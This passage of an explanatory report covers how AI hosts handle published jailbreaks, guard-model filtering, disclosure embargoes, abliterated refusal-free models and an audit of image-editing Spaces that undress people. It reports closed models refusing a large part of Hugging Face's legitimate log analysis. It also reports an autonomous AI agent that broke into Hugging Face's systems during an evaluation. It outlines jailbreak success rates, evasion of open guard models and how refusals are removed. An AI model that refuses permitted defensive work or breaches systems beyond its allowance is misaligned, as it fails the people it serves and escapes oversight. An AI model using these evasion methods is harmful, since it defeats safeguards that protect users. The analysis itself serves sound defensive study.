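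| Hidden instructions in a document | The user | Provider, and any router | Filter built for agents; stronger instructions in the agent | Missed instructions and unprotected self-hosted agents |
| Malicious model file | Whoever loads it | Hub; provider, when it loads the file | Scan and remove; update the loading software | Earlier downloads, files from elsewhere, scanner errors |

### Confirming that the attack works on the hosted model

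A provider can learn little about its own service from a published success rate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight jailbreak methods on three small open-weight models and found large differences between the models. Rewording requests to make them more persuasive worked for all 50 test requests on Vicuna-7B, but for only 36% on Qwen3-8B and 22% on Llama 2-7B.

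Those figures come from a judge model that checked whether the answers were specific and convincing. A weaker judge can give the opposite impression. Translating requests into less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a test that only looked for common refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time according to the judge model. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's answers and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. A provider that relied on the 96.0% figure might hurry to build a filter against an attack that rarely works.

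Testing each prompt once can produce the opposite mistake. If an attack has a probability p of working on each independent attempt, the chance that it works at least once in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. If p is 1%, the chance over 90 attempts is about 60%. Llama 2 refused all of the 50 harmful requests when Nguyen and colleagues sent each one once with no jailbreak. When they sent each request 100 times, the judge model rated at least one answer as harmful for half of the requests, although some of the answers they collected were incoherent or off topic. A provider should therefore repeat its tests many times, at the settings its customers use.

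A provider that can't reproduce an attack may also have made a mistake in the attempt. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) rebuilt attacks from the papers that described them. For six that fell well short of their published results, more careful work cut the average shortfall from 16.2% to 7.6%. A provider should at least run the researchers' own code, if they have released it, before deciding that its models are safe.

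### Finding the affected derivatives

Tan and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts made on a pretrained model work better on its own fine-tuned versions than prompts made on unrelated models. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, add that a jailbreak's strength matters as well as how similarly two models represent text internally. A strong jailbreak may therefore work on models outside the pretrained model's family, but that family is the sensible place to start.

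The search runs mainly from a model to its derivatives. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* that a model passes its weaknesses on to the models people make from it, and not the other way round. If the published attack is on a derivative, a hub should also test the parent, because the flaw may have started there, in which case the parent's other derivatives could have it too.

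The tags that name a derivative's parent are optional, and nobody checks them. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a figure from the Model Atlas research that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face have no documented parent. Some uploaders record the parent only in the configuration file and others only in the README, so *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) searches both. In *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026), a simple program found the right parent in 54.3% of 2,055 test cases by picking out the model names in each model's free-text description.

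For the rest, a hub can compare the weights. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool samples 100 to 300 MB of a model that may take up 15 GB, and compares the sample with those of 37 well-known base models. In a small test on 15 models, run by the tool's makers, it found the right parent for all 13 that had one among the candidates and made no false matches. The tool also recognises quantised copies. A 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 for similarity to its original, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape.

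Casper and colleagues warn that mapping all of Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of comparisons between pairs of models. A defender who starts from one flawed model needs far fewer, because they only have to compare other models with that one. They can also skip models with an incompatible structure and start with the most downloaded. But comparing weights won't reveal a model trained to imitate the flawed one, and people can sometimes hide a model's origin on purpose.

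When a model is available only through another company's API, outsiders cannot compare its weights. Ogawa and colleagues instead use the probabilities that a model assigns to given texts. Their method identified the right parent model 74% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing in most of their tests. But it was this accurate only when they used the examples from the fine-tuning, which an outside investigator will seldom have.

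### Acting before or after the details are public

Advance warning is most useful when a host can prepare a defence. A provider can train a filter on examples of a new jailbreak, and a hub can update its scanners to detect a new kind of malicious file. Warning of a new way to remove a model's refusals is much less useful, since the host can't protect copies already downloaded.

A host may currently get no warning of an attack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, found that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, and that their programmes for chemical and biological weapons require researchers to maintain secrecy even after a fix. They propose an independent clearinghouse that would tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at once, then allow publication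 after a limited embargo. For open-weight models, the clearinghouse would also need to tell the main inference providers, which run copies that the developer can't reach. FLARE-AI, a tool that academic researchers released in July 2026, is a start. It sends reports to CERT/CC, which has coordinated software fixes between companies since 1988.

The more companies a clearinghouse tells, the more likely it is that one of them leaks the details, which is a reason to keep embargoes short. Dahlman (2026) gives 14 days as the maximum embargo on an open-source security mailing list, in a discussion titled *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. In the same discussion, Bachmeyer (2026) quotes a Red Hat engineer whose team was getting reports of the same flaw from several independent finders. If others are about to find an attack anyway, a long embargo mostly delays the defenders who haven't heard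 of it.

Researchers can also publish only part of their work. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) describes a public set of results that omits the riskiest details and a restricted set for reviewers and the affected providers. The LessWrong post *from safety research prompt to cross model universal* reports which models a jailbreak worked on but withholds the prompt, which the writer shared with the developers they could contact. A host that doesn't receive the withheld details can't test its own models against the attack.

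Dziemian and colleagues used a different rule for what to publish. They published 95 successful attacks on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen model that had not worked on any closed model. They gave each developer the attacks on its own models and shared everything with the British and American government AI institutes. This limited the risk to users of closed models, but a small company hosting Qwen probably learned of the 95 attacks when everyone else did.

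Once an attack's details are public, a provider has good reason to switch on a rough filter while still testing and looking for derivatives. Victims need to hear about the attack as soon as possible, so that they can update their software or stop loading a file. A public warning does less good against a misuse attack, and a hub that announces in advance that it will remove a model gives people time to download it.

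## Filtering prompts and outputs at an inference provider

A guard model is separate from the model it protects, so an inference provider can change the guard without altering the protected model's weights or waiting for its developer. Sometimes the provider can do this on the same day that researchers publish an attack.

### The path of a filtered request

When a customer's program sends a provider a prompt for gpt-oss-120b, the provider first checks the account. Each request carries a customer's key, and the provider can refuse the request if it has suspended that customer. For some models, hosts also ask customers who they are and what they want to do.

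An input classifier then checks the prompt. Microsoft runs several classifiers together to rate text as safe, low, medium or high severity for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm. A separate classifier looks for jailbreaks. By default, the filter blocks text rated medium or high. A lower threshold would catch more harmful requests but also block more harmless ones.

If the prompt passes, the model either answers it or refuses because of its safety training. An output classifier then checks the answer. It can catch a harmful request that looked innocent, such as one written in a cipher, as long as the answer is in plain language. Output checks are harder when a service shows the answer word by word. The provider can hold text back until it has checked it, which slows the service, or release text immediately and cut the answer off partway if the classifier flags it.

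The last step is logging and review. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* describes this process for most of Google's own models. If a classifier finds suspicious activity, Google may store the customer's prompts for up to 90 days. Employees may read the flagged prompts and ask the customer to explain them, and Google may suspend a customer who keeps breaking the rules. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has a similar procedure for Bedrock, its service for running models. According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS emails its questions to the customer and may cut off anyone who doesn't reply.

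An attacker whose prompt is blocked can reword it and try again. Review is slow, but a suspension is a bigger obstacle because the attacker then needs a new account.

A provider can do some of this without keeping any text, by counting how often each account triggers the classifiers. In an earlier version of its Bedrock page, AWS said it used such counts to find recurring behaviour and did not store prompts or answers.

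### Adding a newly published attack

The quickest filter to add is a rule that blocks any prompt containing a particular string or pattern. If researchers publish a jailbreak that depends on a fixed passage of text, a provider can block that passage within hours. Attackers can get round the rule by rewording the passage, and the rule will also block people who quote the passage to discuss the attack.

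Adding examples takes a little longer but catches more variants. Some guard models, such as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-safeguard, read a written policy along with each prompt, so the provider only has to add a description of the attack and a few samples to the policy. A provider can also store embeddings (numerical representations) of known attack prompts and block new prompts with similar embeddings.

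Retraining the guard model should cover the widest range of variants of an attack. The provider needs many versions of the attack and harmless prompts that resemble it, so that the model learns to tell them apart. Retraining can also change how the model classifies unrelated prompts, so the provider has to repeat its old tests and run new ones.

A provider can use all of these in turn, starting with a rule on the first day and dropping it once the retrained model is ready. It can also test a rule before enforcing it. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes an "inspect only" setting for Google's filter, Model Armor. Running a new rule in such a mode for an hour of ordinary traffic would show how many harmless requests it would block.

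Routers can also filter, and one rule at a router covers the traffic it sends to dozens of providers, including small companies with no safety staff. But the provider is the better place to block an attack, because its filter covers everything that reaches its machines, including requests from customers who bypass the router by buying directly. The provider also knows exactly which version of the model it runs and can test the attack on it.

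A router can usually identify the customer behind a request more easily than a provider can, because the provider may see all of the router's customers as a single account. If one person tries 50 wordings of the same request and the router spreads them over ten providers, each provider sees about five attempts, mixed in with everyone else's traffic, and only the router can link them to one customer.

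OpenRouter already classifies some prompts by topic, though for market research. Aubakirova and colleagues explain that it labels a random sample of about 0.25% of prompts, using a Google service that reads up to the first 1,000 characters of each. The sample comes from customers who agreed to this in return for a discount. The process runs in memory and produces only total counts for each topic.

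This shows that a router can run a classifier on live traffic. But a safety filter would have to read every prompt, including those of customers who declined, which is 400 times as many. It would also have to read each prompt in full. The average prompt on OpenRouter is over 6,000 tokens, or roughly 24,000 characters of English, so 1,000 characters is about 4% of it, and an attacker could put the harmful part further down. Finally, a topic label such as "programming" doesn't distinguish a request to fix a website from a request to break into one.

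### Why most flags are false alarms

Harmful requests are probably a very small part of most providers' traffic, so most of the requests that even an accurate filter flags will be harmless. Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its filter detects 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones.

Suppose an inference provider's filter screens 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. If it catches 950 of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other 9,999,000, it raises 49,995 false alarms. Only 1.9% of its 50,945 flags are then correct.

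If h is the harmful share of requests, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is hd / (hd + (1 − h)f). When h is tiny, f matters far more than d. In the example, raising detection from 95% to 100% would add only 50 correct flags, but halving the false-alarm rate would remove about 25,000 false flags.

A second check on the flagged requests helps a great deal. For example, it might keep 95% of the true flags and clear 98% of the false ones.

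| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | – |
| After the first check | 950 | 49,995 | 1.9% |
| After the second check | about 903 | about 1,000 | 47% |

The second check runs on only about 0.5% of the traffic, so the provider can use a much larger guard model for it. At one minute per flag, a person can then review the remaining flags in 32 hours instead of 849. However, the two checks together miss about 98 harmful requests, compared with 50 for the first check alone.

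The improvement depends on the second check making different mistakes from the first. Two guard models trained on similar data may both wrongly flag a crime novelist's prompt about a murder. If the second check cleared only half of the false alarms, the share of flags that are correct would rise from 1.9% to 3.5%.

More people try an attack once it is published, so a larger share of the filter's flags can be correct. If harmful requests rose tenfold to 10,000 and the filter's error rates stayed the same, 16% of the first check's flags would be correct. Reading the flags is therefore most useful in the days after an attack is published, provided that the provider has already trained the filter to recognise it.

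Attackers also try more than once. If each wording has a 95% chance of detection and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 20 wordings has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. But that person will set off the filter about 19 times, while an ordinary customer who sends 20 requests will usually not set it off at all. A provider that looks at accounts as well as single requests can therefore spot persistent attackers even when one of their prompts succeeds.

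Whether a false-alarm rate of 0.5% is tolerable depends on what the provider does with a flag. If it blocks the request, one harmless request in 200 fails. A person chatting may hardly notice, but an agent that makes 200 calls to finish a job would trigger an average of one false alarm per job. Most customers will never see a false alarm, but people who work with dangerous material for legitimate reasons may see them constantly.

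AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock* acknowledges that safety mechanisms can't tell malicious intent from a legitimate need. Its examples of legitimate needs include police analysts reading threats and health workers processing notes about a crisis. It advises such customers to check that the model's terms allow their work and then test several models on their own data.

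### When filters block the defenders

In July 2026 Hugging Face ran into this problem while investigating a break-in to its own systems. An attacker had uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's machines, then stolen credentials and spread to several internal clusters. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that an autonomous AI agent did all of this, leaving a log of more than 17,000 events.

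The company wanted AI models to read the log, reconstruct the timeline and work out which credentials the attacker had touched. It first tried leading closed models through commercial APIs. The log was full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face later named the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said they had refused a large part of the work.

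Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Self-hosting also kept the attacker's data, including the stolen credentials in it, inside the company.

The attacker did not have this problem. When Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, it did not know which model had driven the attack. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the intrusion had happened during an evaluation of its own models.

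A filter with an average false-alarm rate of 0.5% would have stopped about 85 of 17,000 ordinary requests. The rate was far higher for these responders because nearly everything they sent resembled an attack. A provider that reports only its average would not notice such a group of customers.

Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advised other companies to choose a capable model they can run themselves and to vet it before an incident. This is sound advice for organisations with the hardware. In the comments under the disclosure, one reader asked whether a smaller company without a large server could do the same, and another replied that four small AI workstations would be enough for GLM-5.2. The company would still need to have bought them before the attack.

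Alternatively, hosts can make exceptions for people they have verified. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* argues that the provider lacked a way to check who was asking and where the logs came from. OpenMined, a non-profit, is promoting its own technology for supplying that proof, but the diagnosis doesn't depend on the product. Anthropic already has a Cyber Verification Program for customers who do security work, and Google Cloud offers access to it for some Claude models. An inference provider could do the same for an open-weight model by loosening the filter for verified accounts. Customers would have to enrol before an emergency, because an identity check during a break-in would delay their response.

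A host can make an exception to its own filter, but this doesn't help if the model itself refuses the request because of its training. Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't distinguish between filter blocks and model refusals. With an open-weight model, a provider can address both, because it can also serve verified customers a version that refuses less.

### What the large hosts do by default

Cloud companies do much less to monitor open-weight models than to monitor the newest closed ones.

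Microsoft has the most extensive default filter. It checks prompts and answers for the four kinds of harm described earlier, at medium severity. It also checks prompts for jailbreaks and answers for copyrighted text and code. For Meta's Llama 3.2 vision models, though, the filter checks only text, not images.

How easily customers can turn the filter off depends on how they use the model. Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*, written for the company's older portal, covers serverless models, which run on machines Microsoft manages. Customers can turn off filtering for each of these models when they deploy it or later. The filter also doesn't run if they call the model through an API other than Microsoft's Model Inference API. Elsewhere, however, Microsoft says that only customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme can apply to modify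 the filters on models sold by Azure.

AWS describes less blocking on Bedrock. It checks images for child sexual abuse material, may block requests that contain it, and may report them to the authorities. It may also run other automated checks. In the earlier version of its page, these included classifiers on other companies' models and on models that customers had fine-tuned.

AWS retains data for only some models. For OpenAI's closed models, it keeps traffic for up to 30 days if a classifier flags it, but it exempts gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b from this retention. For Anthropic's Claude Fable models, it keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, except that of certain exempted customers. AWS's *Data retention* adds that most models on Bedrock don't require human review.

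Google Cloud turns off prompt logging by default for the many open-weight models it hosts, including GLM 5.2, several DeepSeek models and gpt-oss. But for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and OpenAI's flagship models, it normally logs every prompt and response for up to 30 days.

Google has also left more of the filtering to customers. According to Google Cloud's *Fully-managed Llama models*, its Llama 4 service doesn't use Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, although the services for previous versions did. Customers who want Llama Guard must deploy their own copy and send it each prompt and response. That copy can process only one image per request, while Llama 4 accepts three. Customers can also use Model Armor and set its thresholds themselves.

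| Host | Default filter on open-weight models | What customers can choose | Text kept to detect abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Blocks four kinds of harm at medium severity; checks prompts for jailbreaks | Turning it off for serverless models in the older portal | Monitors for abuse; some customers can apply to change this |
| Amazon Bedrock | Checks images for child abuse material; may run other classifiers | Their own retention setting | None for gpt-oss |
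| Google Cloud | No Llama Guard on Llama 4 | Model Armor, or their own copy of Llama Guard | None by default |
| OpenRouter | Screens for child sexual abuse material | Sharing prompts for a discount | None by default, with some exceptions |

Closed models may be monitored more partly because they are more capable, but contracts probably explain much of the rest. AWS says that some developers require human review as a condition of access to their models. The developer of a closed model can insist on this because the cloud company can't offer the model without its agreement. Once a developer has released weights under a permissive licence, a host needs no further agreement, so it has no such condition to meet.

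When researchers publish an attack that people have already been using, a provider that keeps logs for 30 days can run its new classifier over the past month's requests and find the accounts involved. Without logs, it can only start looking from that day. But logs put customers' private text at risk, so a provider might reasonably keep only flagged requests, as AWS does for OpenAI's closed models.

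### How much a default filter stops

A default filter only helps against the harms it covers. Microsoft's four categories don't include malicious software, and its standard check on code looks for copying. This may explain a result from the security company PointGuard AI, which tested DeepSeek-R1 on Azure with and without Microsoft's filters. When PointGuard AI tried to get the model to write virus code, the model failed the test 93.3% of the time in both cases. The filters helped with some other attacks, but the overall risk score fell only from 8.4 to 8.3 out of 10.

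PointGuard AI sells security products and devised the score itself, so its overall verdict should be treated with some caution. The virus result is more convincing because it is what one would expect from the categories. If someone publishes a jailbreak for writing malware, turning on a ready-made filter may do nothing to stop it, so the provider should test the filter on that jailbreak.

A filter that detects 95% of a fixed set of known attacks could detect a far smaller share of prompts from an attacker who adapts. If the provider uses an open guard model such as Llama Guard, an attacker can download it, test thousands of wordings against it, and send the provider only one that passed. The provider then sees a single unflagged request, so counting flags per account doesn't help.

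Providers can make this harder by keeping their own trained version of the guard model private and changing it from time to time. The attacker then has to experiment on the live service, where the guard model flags each failed attempt. If the provider also uses an output classifier, the attacker must find a prompt that gets past the first classifier and leads the model to an answer that gets past the second.

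### One model name, many services

A customer who sees "DeepSeek-V3.2" in a provider's list can't tell from the name whether the provider filters prompts or outputs. Li and colleagues, who studied traffic on the router AI Ping in late 2025, argue that customers are choosing a service, of which the model is only one part. They define a service by the model version, the provider, the interface, the amount of text it accepts, the price, the speed, the reliability and the time of measurement. Providers may also quantise or fine-tune a model, rewrite prompts or add safety layers without changing the name.

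Li and colleagues found large differences between providers in what they measured, which makes uniform filtering unlikely, although they didn't measure the safety layers themselves. Some providers, for example, reported an error as a success with an empty answer. A customer who gets an empty answer can't tell whether a filter blocked the request, the model generated no text or the server failed. Bedrock, by contrast, returns an explicit error when it blocks suspected child abuse material.

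Customers can easily switch between these services. Li and colleagues tested 18 providers and found that, on average, 12.2 supported each model through an OpenAI-compatible interface, so a customer's program could move between them with few changes. Prices for popular models were mostly within 5% of the developer's own. Several of the researchers work for AI Ping, which benefits if customers think they need a router, but finding similar prices across providers doesn't obviously help sell one.

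Customers mostly cared about speed. In the study, 77.1% of default routing settings favoured performance. This could penalise providers that filter, because a guard model takes time to run. On a router that defaults to the fastest provider, as Hugging Face's does, a provider whose filter adds a short delay might lose traffic to a competitor even if no customer decided against filtering.

Routers could correct for this. Li and colleagues treat some properties as requirements that a provider must meet before the router compares speed and price. For example, the router rules out any provider that can't handle a document's length. A router could also require filtering, either when customers ask for it or by default. A shop that runs a public chatbot would then get a filtered service without researching every provider, but a customer looking for harmful output would change the setting.

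### A host that sells models without refusals

Some hosts compete by offering fewer restrictions. Abliteration.ai, founded in Palo Alto in 2025, sells access to open-weight models that it has altered so that they rarely refuse requests. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* covers its latest model, an altered version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 that the company released in September 2026.

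The method, orthogonalisation, relies on a pattern in the model's internal activity that appears when it is about to refuse. Engineers find the pattern by comparing the model's activity on requests it refuses with its activity on requests it answers. They then change the weights so that the model can no longer produce the pattern. Abliteration.ai claims that the model's other abilities stay the same. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that its models still won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm.

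Abliteration.ai's customers can use a large uncensored model through a browser or an API key, without the expensive hardware needed to run one. Its page *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API* says that most programs written for OpenAI's interface will work with the service, so a customer whose request another host has blocked can send it there with little effort. The page also says that the company keeps no prompts or answers, so nobody would be able to examine the request later.

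Abliteration.ai says it serves defenders. Security teams test their own systems by attacking them, and a model that refuses to write an attack is little use for this. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reports that a co-founder, Devon, thinks defenders need to reproduce what criminals do so they can move as fast as possible. Some security firms told reporters that such models were valuable for advanced testing, while others preferred to fine-tune existing models themselves.

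Critics expect the same service to help attackers. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compared the altered models to sociopaths and predicted that people would use them to do harm. Ejaaz Ahamadeen, an investor, expected a grey market of companies selling jailbroken versions of well-known models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that American companies could sell dangerous capabilities without any regulation.

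Hugging Face's experience shows that the need the company describes is real, but Hugging Face managed with Z.ai's standard GLM-5.2 on its own machines and did not report having to remove the model's refusals. Writing new attacks may well require a less restricted model than reading a log of old ones does. The seller could support both tasks without dealing with strangers, but Abliteration.ai has no robust identity checks yet. Its optional moderation layer protects a business from its own users but does not stop a customer who wants the harmful output.

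Excessive refusals also help create this market. Gizmodo reports that many customers complained when Anthropic's Fable 5 refused harmless questions about biology and computer security. If a provider reduces false alarms, or verifies security researchers and gives them more freedom, fewer honest customers will have a reason to move to an unfiltered host, though people who want to do harm will still be able to use one.

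## Checking whether a host really filters

A host can advertise a filter or forbid a use in its policy without stopping anything. Outsiders usually can't inspect the filter, so they have to test the service. The European non-profit AI Forensics tested Hugging Face's Spaces, the demo apps that visitors run in a browser. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) describes the audit and its results.

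The audit covered non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual pictures of real people made without their agreement. Hugging Face's policy prohibits sexual content created without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. Bouchaud and Semenzin wanted to know whether anything on the platform enforced those rules.

### Three tests

They first reviewed the source code. On 25 June 2026 they collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 categories. They then used an AI model, GLM-5.2, to search the code of those that produce images or video for any checks on users' inputs or the outputs. The review covered nearly 500 Spaces, according to a letter from US Senator Margaret Hassan on the website of Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). Only 3% (about 15 Spaces) showed signs of checking their output, mostly with a ready-made checker from the image generator Stable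 Diffusion. None checked prompts or uploaded pictures.

The researchers also tested whether the models themselves could produce nudity, since missing filters would matter little if they couldn't. They gave each of the nine models behind the top-ranked image-editing Spaces an AI-generated picture of a person and the same plain six-word request to undress her. Seven complied. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, notes that ChatGPT and Gemini refuse this kind of request.

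Finally, to see what people ask for, the researchers set up dummy image-editing Spaces that recorded each submission and returned an error message instead of a picture. In one week they collected 1,081 unique submissions in 33 languages. Google's AI model Gemma 4 sorted them. The numbers in the last column below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Submissions | Share | Approximate number |
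|---|---|---|
| All | – | 1,081 |
| Sexual | 73% of all | 789 |
| Seeking to undress or sexualise the person pictured | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |

Women were the targets in 95% of the requests to undress or sexualise someone. Recognisable people, such as celebrities, featured in only 3.6% of requests. The rest appeared to show ordinary people, though the researchers couldn't tell how many of the pictures were AI-generated.

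### How much the tests prove

A Space's code doesn't show safeguards that run elsewhere. The Space may send prompts to another company's service, which could have its own filter, or the model itself may refuse. A reviewer can also miss a checker that a software library switches on by default. A filter that does appear in the code may work badly. Some of the Spaces that produce images or video may be unable to undress anyone, so the 97% without a visible filter may not all be dangerous.

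The second test removes some of this doubt, because seven models produced the pictures. IBTimes UK's *Hugging Face Exposed as Hub for AI Deepfake Nudes* reports that the researchers tested nine Spaces, whereas Bouchaud and Semenzin write that they prompted the models behind the Spaces. Testing a model outside its Space would bypass any filter that the Space's creator had added, but this probably changes little, since the code review found so few filters. The result shows what someone who picks a popular image editor is likely to find, but it can't give a rate for all 1.5 million Spaces.

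The figure of 73% is harder to interpret. Bouchaud and Semenzin call it a lower bound because they didn't advertise their Spaces as sexual. That is reasonable for Spaces that do, but the figure may be too high for image editors in general, because people whose requests ChatGPT or Gemini refuse have to keep looking and may try a new, unknown Space, while someone who wants to remove a background can use those services.

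The researchers also can't say how many people were involved, because they protected visitors' privacy by not recording accounts or internet addresses. A visitor who got an error message might well have reworded the request and tried again, and each new wording counted as a separate submission. If 40 people had each tried ten wordings, they would account for about half of the sexual requests.

Classification errors matter most for the smallest group. If Gemma wrongly marked 2% of the roughly 736 other sexual requests as targeting a minor, about 15 of the 53 would be mistakes. The researchers checked some of its labels by hand but don't report how often it was wrong. In a later technical note, they put the share targeting children at up to 4.5% of all submissions, slightly below the 4.9% implied by the original figures. Even so, a few dozen such requests in a week, on Spaces that nobody had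 promoted, would be enough reason for a host to act.

### Could Hugging Face filter every Space?

According to Hassan's letter, Hugging Face reportedly told the magazine WIRED that it was working on a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image-editing tools had adopted, and that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform would not be technically possible. Paul Bouchaud, the audit's lead researcher, argued that Hugging Face could introduce systems to monitor both prompts and outputs, according to IBTimes UK's *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children*.

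The technical objection to filtering Spaces is that a Space can contain any code its creator likes. One might take prompts from a text box, another might take them from an uploaded file, and a third might forward everything to an outside company. To filter them all, Hugging Face would have to recognise prompts and pictures in the traffic of every app, including apps whose creators want to hide them.

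Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026) argue in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* that most image editors vary much less than this. Of the 55 image-editing Spaces trending on Hugging Face, 83% used Gradio, a framework for building AI demos. Gradio gives nearly every app an interface that other programs can call, so a tester can automatically send a picture to most of these Spaces and examine the result. Bouchaud and Faddoul built a system to do this. They propose checking whether the output is sexual and whether it still shows the face from the original picture. Existing open-source tools can do both. In August 2026 their system found multiple Spaces that could undress the person in a picture.

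Bouchaud and Faddoul concede that the method has gaps. Someone has to choose how similar two faces must be to count as the same person. A nudity detector can miss degrading pictures of people who are still dressed. The method also fails when a Space makes a fake of a celebrity without an input picture. They don't report how many Spaces they tested or how often the system was wrong, so their prototype shows that automatic testing is feasible, but not how accurate it would be across the platform.

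Hugging Face and its critics are partly talking about different measures. Reading every live request in every Space may be impossible, but testing each image editor from outside is much easier and would be enough to enforce a rule. Hugging Face could test image editors when their creators publish them and again when the code changes, and pause any that fail until the creator adds a filter. It would need to vary the test pictures, or a creator could write code that refuses only those pictures.

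Consent is a harder problem, because neither a live filter nor an automatic test can tell whether the person in a picture has agreed. Bouchaud and Semenzin don't object to sexual content that everyone involved has consented to. A host could ask for proof of consent, which would be slow and intrusive, or block edits that undress any recognisable person, which would also stop people from making such edits to pictures of themselves. For a free public demo, that restriction seems minor.

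Hugging Face can find some of the material by searching tags and posts, which requires no new technology. Bouchaud and Semenzin found Spaces whose creators had tagged them as unsafe for work, and posts that compared undressing services by price and by how well they preserved the victim's face.

People also disagree about whether the company should be responsible at all. Dotekomanie's *EU chce zakázat AI svlékací aplikace* (2026) summarises open-source supporters' argument that the platform only hosts models and isn't liable for their misuse. AI Forensics replies that a company that hosts such tools on a large scale, while banning their use, should enforce its own ban. This reply is more persuasive for Spaces, which Hugging Face can switch off while people are using them, than for model files that people have already downloaded.

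Control over Spaces could still prevent a good deal of abuse. Bouchaud and Semenzin write that people who make these pictures typically use cloud services rather than run a model themselves. Some would move to another host or run the model at home, but either takes more effort than using a free tool in the browser.

### Questions from politicians

Hassan, the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee, sent her letter to Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, on 30 July 2026, two days after the audit came out. She asked how the company reviews image-editing Spaces before they become public, how many it had found that could make such pictures, how many it had removed, and how a victim can report a tool. She also asked whether it had ever tried to filter prompts or scan outputs and, if so, which technical limits had prevented it.

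Hassan asked Hugging Face to answer by 20 August, but neither she nor the company appears to have published a reply. Answers would settle much of the dispute, since outsiders can't see what the company has tried.

Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the police reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom.

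### The EU ban

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without the person's explicit consent. Nobody may place such a system on the market, put it into service or use it. A second clause covers child sexual abuse material. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the text. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

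The ban therefore applies to people who use such a system as well as those who offer it. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that national authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the ban. Individuals and organisations can complain to them or go directly to court.

The ban covers general tools as well as those built for undressing people. According to SMARTmania's *Přísný zákaz AI porna. Evropská unie tvrdě zaklekla na „svlékací aplikace“* (2026), which draws on information from the Czech telecommunications regulator, a general tool is covered if it lacks adequate safeguards and its misuse is reasonably foreseeable and can be reproduced by others without much technical modification. AI Forensics' second test comes close to checking those conditions. One plain request was enough for seven models, and after the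 audit's publication it would be difficult to call the misuse unforeseeable.

It is less clear which safeguards are adequate. The Commission has published draft guidelines and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027. Its earlier guidelines on the Act's other prohibitions offer some indication. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025), the Commission expects providers to rule out prohibited uses in their terms and to adopt measures such as technical safeguards, user controls and restrictions on use. On that reading, a written policy alone wouldn't be enough. But the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* states that those earlier guidelines are not binding and that authoritative interpretation belongs to the EU's Court of Justice.

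Whether the ban applies to a host is also unsettled. The earlier guidelines define a provider as someone who develops an AI system, or has it developed, and makes it available in the EU. This describes the creator of a Space better than Hugging Face. Stan reports the criticism that the ban will miss its target because the tools are on Hugging Face, upstream of the apps. That seems right for model files, which someone must still build into an app, but too pessimistic for Spaces, because a Space with an upload button is already an app that its creator offers to the public. Hugging Face could argue that it only supplies the hardware, but a regulator could answer that the company also ranks the Spaces and lets visitors run them for free.

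The Commission has so far approached intermediaries through a different law, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. On the day the ban took effect, it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop undressing apps from spreading. The Brussels Times does not list Hugging Face among the companies asked.

### An audit that others can repeat

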